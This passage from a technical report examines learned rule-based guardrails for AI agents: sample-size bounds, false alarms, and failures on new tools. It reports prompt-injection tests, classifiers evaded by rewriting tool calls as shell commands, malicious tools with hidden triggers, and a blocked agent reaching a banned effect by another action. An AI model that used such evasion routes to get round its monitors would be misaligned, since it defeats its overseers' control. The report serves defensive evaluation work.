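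Ma and colleagues say that AutoSpec uses predicates to handle open-ended tools, context and an agent's history. This keeps the rules short by moving the difficult decisions into code that readers of the rules don't see. Their complexity measure counts rules and predicates, so a predicate with a thousand lines of code counts the same as one that compares two words. A reviewer therefore needs to see more than a predicate's name. A few examples on each side of its boundary, such as the closest position to the stove that still counts as safe, would make its meaning much clearer.

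### When the list grows long

A long list of rules may be hard to understand as a whole, even if each rule is easy to read. Suppose a guardrail has 200 bans. To explain why it blocked a call, an engineer needs to find only one ban that applies. To explain why it let a call through, the engineer has to find an unmet condition in each of the 200. People may also find it harder to understand an explanation of why the guardrail did not act. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people understood a system better when it explained why it had done something than when it explained why it had not.

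The format of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered questions faster and more accurately about decision sets, where each rule stands alone, than about decision lists, where a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Another study they cite found that people did better with decision tables than with other formats, including rules. A developer could show reviewers a table of which common calls are allowed or forbidden and keep the logical rules for the guardrail.

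Helper predicates can shorten a long list of rules, but each one adds a definition for the reader to check. In the experiment on family relations, a program for great-grandparents needed eight rules without a helper for "parent" and three with one. The shorter version appeared to help only in the hardest condition, where the names were meaningless and the students did not have to name the relation first, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

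A rule also does not record why somebody wanted it. In 1983 William Clancey used MYCIN, a medical expert system, to question whether plain if-then rules were enough when people other than the original author had to change them. A learned rule has no author to ask, so the examples that produced it are the best record of its purpose. If the second network ban had come with a link to the stolen-credentials trace, the developer could have tested the broad exception on that case, with the user requesting the script, and seen that it reopened the security hole.

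## Do the rules hold up on new actions, tools and tasks?

A rule set can fit every example in a log and still misclassify the next call. In theory, a few hundred examples are enough to make such errors uncommon, as long as the labels are right and the agent keeps doing the same kind of work. But an agent's tools, users and tasks change. AutoSpec's 70/30 test split one collection of traces at random, so it did not measure how well the rules work on a new tool. No published experiment appears to have tested ILP-learned rules for a language-model agent in this way. The closest evidence comes from other guardrails, several of which blocked many more harmless calls when the tools or the form of the calls changed.

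### How many examples does a learner need?

Suppose a learner returns a rule set that fits all its examples. It might fit them only by luck, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a short argument for how many examples make that unlikely. Call a rule set bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a share ε of future calls. A bad rule set gets one randomly drawn call right with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and m independent calls right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If there are |H| possible rule sets, the probability that at least one bad one fits all m examples is at most |H| × (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough that

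m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of labelled examples, |H| is the number of rule sets the language bias permits, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, δ is the risk that the guarantee fails, and ln is the natural logarithm. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) uses this result, known as the Blumer bound, for ILP. A developer can calculate m before collecting any data, as *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) points out.

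The earlier counts of 1.6 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10²⁰ possible rule sets came from vocabularies of 20 and 200 predicates. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound gives these numbers of examples:

| Possible rule sets | At most 5% error | At most 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10¹¹ | about 580 | about 2,900 |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The larger vocabulary makes the search space more than a billion times bigger but requires only about 70% more examples, because m depends on the logarithm of |H|. Extra predicates therefore increase computing time much more than the number of labels needed. A smaller vocabulary still requires fewer examples, but as Cropper and Dumančić note, it leads to fewer errors only if it can express the right answer.

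These are worst-case figures. With 24 predicates, there are about 8.7 × 10¹¹ sets of up to three rules with up to three conditions each. AutoSpec learned from roughly 134 code traces in its 70/30 test. Even if its rules had fitted every one of those traces, the bound would guarantee only an error rate below 23%. The rules seem to have made two errors on the 57 test traces.

The bound is less reassuring about rare accidents because ε counts misses and false alarms together. If 1% of an agent's actions are forbidden, rules that allow every action are wrong only 1% of the time, well within a limit of 5%. To guarantee that the rules miss at most 5% of forbidden actions, the developer has to apply the bound to forbidden examples alone. That requires about 580 forbidden examples, which would take a log of about 58,000 actions to collect.

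The bound also assumes that the labels are correct and that some permitted rule set fits them all. Some learners, such as ILASP and MaxSynth, can leave examples unexplained. For them, a similar bound applies to how far the true error can exceed the error on the examples. This bound uses 1/(2ε²) instead of 1/ε, which raises the first figure in the table from about 580 to about 5,800.

The last assumption is that past and future calls are independent draws from the same source. A log of 580 calls from three long sessions contains much less information than 580 calls from different sessions. Giving the agent a new tool changes the source, so the bound no longer applies.

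### What a clean test shows

A separate test avoids some of these problems because it checks the finished rules directly, but a test without errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. AutoSpec reported no misses on its code test, where most of the published results imply 38 unsafe traces. If the true miss rate were 7.6%, the rules would still have a 5% chance of catching all 38, because (1 − 0.076)³⁸ ≈ 0.05. The test can therefore rule out only miss rates above 7.6% at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence, the rules would have to catch 299 forbidden cases without a miss.

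Repeating a case adds less information than finding a new one. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on Claude Code in auto mode. The attacks hid instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below 0.4%. If all ten repetitions of an attack ended the same way, there would be only 72 separate results, and the upper limit would be 4.1%. The test is also weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, because the same attacks succeeded in an average of only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models without it.

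### How false alarms add up

The more calls an agent makes, the more likely its guardrail is to block a harmless one. If the guardrail blocks each harmless call with probability f, independently of the others, the probability of blocking at least one in n harmless calls is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate per call | Runs of 50 calls with a false alarm | Runs of 200 calls with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
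| 0.4% | 18% | 55% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% |
| 8.5% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The first and last rates come from Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode. Auto mode's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check, which alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. It then reasons about the calls it flagged, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anyone designing a guardrail for long runs faces the same pressure to accept more misses, and setting MaxSynth's weights requires an explicit choice about how to trade misses against false alarms.

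False alarms are not independent in practice, since an agent that repeats one kind of call may trigger the same rule many times. The false alarms then fall in fewer runs, with more in each. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of one customer's session transcripts contained a refusal, and some of those refusals must have been correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, independent false alarms alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 calls. The sessions may have been short, many calls may have skipped the classifier, or the false alarms may have clustered.

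A developer can find out by testing whole runs. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that before researchers blame an agent's failures on the length of a task, they should compare its success on long tasks with a prediction from matched short stages. The same comparison would work for interruptions. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) already counts a harmless task as a false alarm if the defence needlessly refuses any step in it. Its system, ReDiR, which influences what the agent proposes, had no false alarms on 50 tasks, 30 of which used databases, terminals or other tools outside the domain it had learned from. This is the most encouraging result on unfamiliar tools, although no false alarms in 30 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

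The effect of a false alarm depends on whether the agent has another legitimate way to do the task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code usually has to retry once after a false alarm. Repeating the same call doesn't help with a fixed logical rule, which always returns the same result for the same facts, so the agent has to try something different. If no legitimate option remains, Claude Code soon has to hand control to the user, or end the run if there is no user to ask.

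### When the tools change

A rule that relies on tool names is unlikely to work on new tools. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested a simple rule of this kind on 1,220 steps from four domains of the AgentDojo benchmark. The rule memorised whether most uses of each tool were safe or unsafe, and gave unfamiliar tools the most common label overall. Its F1 was 0.90 on new runs from familiar domains but 0.50 on a domain it had not seen. Only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain, and the rule missed all 209 unsafe steps with unfamiliar tool names. An ILP system whose only facts were tool names would have the same problem.

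Predicates about what a tool does should work more widely. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tried a fixed rule that flagged a step if the tool's name began with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", and the tag "INFORMATION" appeared earlier in the run. It caught 97% of the unsafe steps and had an F1 of 0.80. However, they chose the verbs after looking at the data, and the tag comes from the benchmark's attack templates, which wrap it around planted instructions. A real attacker has no reason to include the tag, but it appears in every unsafe step, so an ILP system that had a predicate for it would probably use it. Testing on a random 30% of the data would not expose the mistake, because the tag would be there too.

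Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, tested a trained guardrail, VISTA-Guard, on unseen families of tools. They studied malicious tools that behave normally until a call meets hidden conditions, and then do harm. VISTA-Guard makes three trial calls to a tool, counts warnings and inconsistencies in the results, and passes these counts and the details of the final call to a language model. The table also includes BERT, an older and smaller language model that they trained on the same kind of input.

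| Guardrail and test | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, original benchmark | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard, unseen tools | 2.4% | 25.5% |
| BERT, original benchmark | 8.0% | 48.1% |
| BERT, unseen tools | 73.3% | 2.7% |

On unseen tools, VISTA-Guard's false alarms increased fivefold, while BERT began to accept most malicious calls. A developer therefore cannot assume that a guardrail will block more calls when the input is unfamiliar. The unseen tools came from two other benchmarks, so other differences between the benchmarks may also have contributed to these changes.

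A guardrail can misjudge even a familiar action if the agent writes it differently. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote tool calls as shell commands with the same effect and tested 11 guardrail configurations. On the AgentDojo steps, the false-alarm rates of four of the five specialised guardrails rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard's rate, for example, rose from 7.8% to 29%. The rates for the fifth, StepGuard, and for most of the general-purpose language models hardly changed. A parser of about forty lines removed the increase by turning each command back into the original call.

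That repair suits logical rules, which need a parser anyway to supply their facts. But the parser could always recover the tool calls here because the researchers had generated the commands from them, and it would not work on arbitrary programs. If the parser failed to recognise a forbidden command, a logical ban would usually let it through, whereas the specialised guardrails mostly erred by flagging allowed commands.

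*StepGuard* (2026) analyses 307 false alarms and 268 misses that its system made on several benchmarks. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false alarms, and 17.5% of the misses involved a malicious tool or a misunderstanding of what a tool did. Writing predicates for a new tool also requires understanding what the tool does. If a developer doesn't realise that a "share" function also makes a file public, the resulting facts will omit this, and the learner can't discover it from them.

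The kind of violation can change too. In tests for *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of AgentDojo's planted instructions, with about the same share of false alarms in both cases. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that its small guardrail handles unfamiliar formats much better than the model it started from, but makes no claim about entirely new tools, policies or safety domains.

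### What blocking hides

Once a guardrail is running, its decisions affect the data for the next round of learning. Suppose a rule bans uploads to unfamiliar websites and blocks 1,000 uploads in a month, 20 of which would have leaked something. Nobody knows which 20, because none of the uploads happened.

If the developer labels all 1,000 blocked uploads as forbidden, the rule will seem to have perfect precision, although 98% of its blocks were false alarms, and the learner will keep it. If the developer leaves the blocked uploads out, the new log will contain no forbidden uploads. A learner that uses only this log will drop the ban, because the shortest rule set that fits the log has no rule about uploads.

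Misses are easier to discover, since some cause visible damage. Over time, the developer therefore learns more from the log about what the rules wrongly allowed than about what they wrongly blocked. Reviewers can partly correct this by judging a random sample of blocked calls. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain about two real leaks, enough to show that most of the blocks were unnecessary. A sandbox like Caper's can also show what a blocked command would have done to local files, though not what an outside service would have done with an upload.

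When a guardrail is in use, many labels for the calls it refuses would be missing or would depend on guesswork. The published tests mostly avoid this problem. Nguyen and colleagues ran VEPA on recorded traces and gave every guardrail the same labels after each batch, regardless of what the guardrail had decided.

A blocked agent may also reach the banned effect through an action that the rule does not mention. Its calls after the block no longer follow the same distribution as those in the old log, so neither the sample-size bound nor a replay of that log can predict the miss rate. Developers need to test the agent with the guardrail on and check both which calls it refused and what happened to the files, accounts and data.

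### Keeping the rules current

When actions, tools or tasks change, the obvious response is to relearn the rules from new labels. Ma and colleagues say that a new tool only requires new predicates, which developers can add through AgentSpec's existing interface. They also point out that the examples AutoSpec cannot get right show where a predicate is missing. But this helps only after somebody has labelled such an example, which for a new kind of harm may not happen until the first accident.

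Relearning is slow when harm is rare. If an agent misuses a new tool once in 1,000 calls, meeting VEPA's standard of 13 supporting cases would take about 13,000 calls. Reviewers may also struggle to find the step at fault in a long run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested automatic methods for finding the critical mistake in failed runs. Existing methods found it in 35–50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones. These were failures to complete a task, not safety violations, but labelling an unsafe run involves a similar search.

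Regression tests on old cases can stop a new rule from undoing an earlier correction, but they cannot show how the rule treats a tool newer than those cases. They can also preserve a policy that the company has abandoned. VEPA discards a rewritten rule's old record and tests the rule against every stored case it now covers. If the company has reversed its policy, cases from before the change will count against the new rule until somebody removes or relabels them.

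Some changes, such as one of the accounting firm's clients hiring an employee, only require adding new facts, not relearning the rules. But somebody has to keep those facts up to date.

The guardrail could ask a person about calls that no rule covers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that reviewing every action before it runs is incompatible with long, unattended work. Even asking only about uncovered calls would raise 22 to 40 questions in a run of 200 calls, at VEPA's final coverage of 80% to 89%. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command after that many prompts.

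A language model can instead judge the calls that no rule covers. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on their mixed benchmarks, giving the model the relevant rules as context but not letting it overrule them. The combination scored higher than every guardrail it was compared with.

Another option is to allow some kinds of action without any check, but this can let through many actions that should be blocked. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as vague instructions to clean up branches or restart a service. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that should have been blocked, a miss rate of 81%. The reported rates imply that 51 of those misses never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some actions, such as edits inside the project, without running the classifier. This account is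 second-hand, and a language model did much of the labelling, with some human verification. But it suggests that almost half of the misses would have happened even with a better classifier.

A company should therefore block a new tool that can do irreversible damage until a developer has written the predicates and tested the rules on staged misuse. If the rules caught all of 59 different staged cases, that would support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, provided that the cases resembled real ones.
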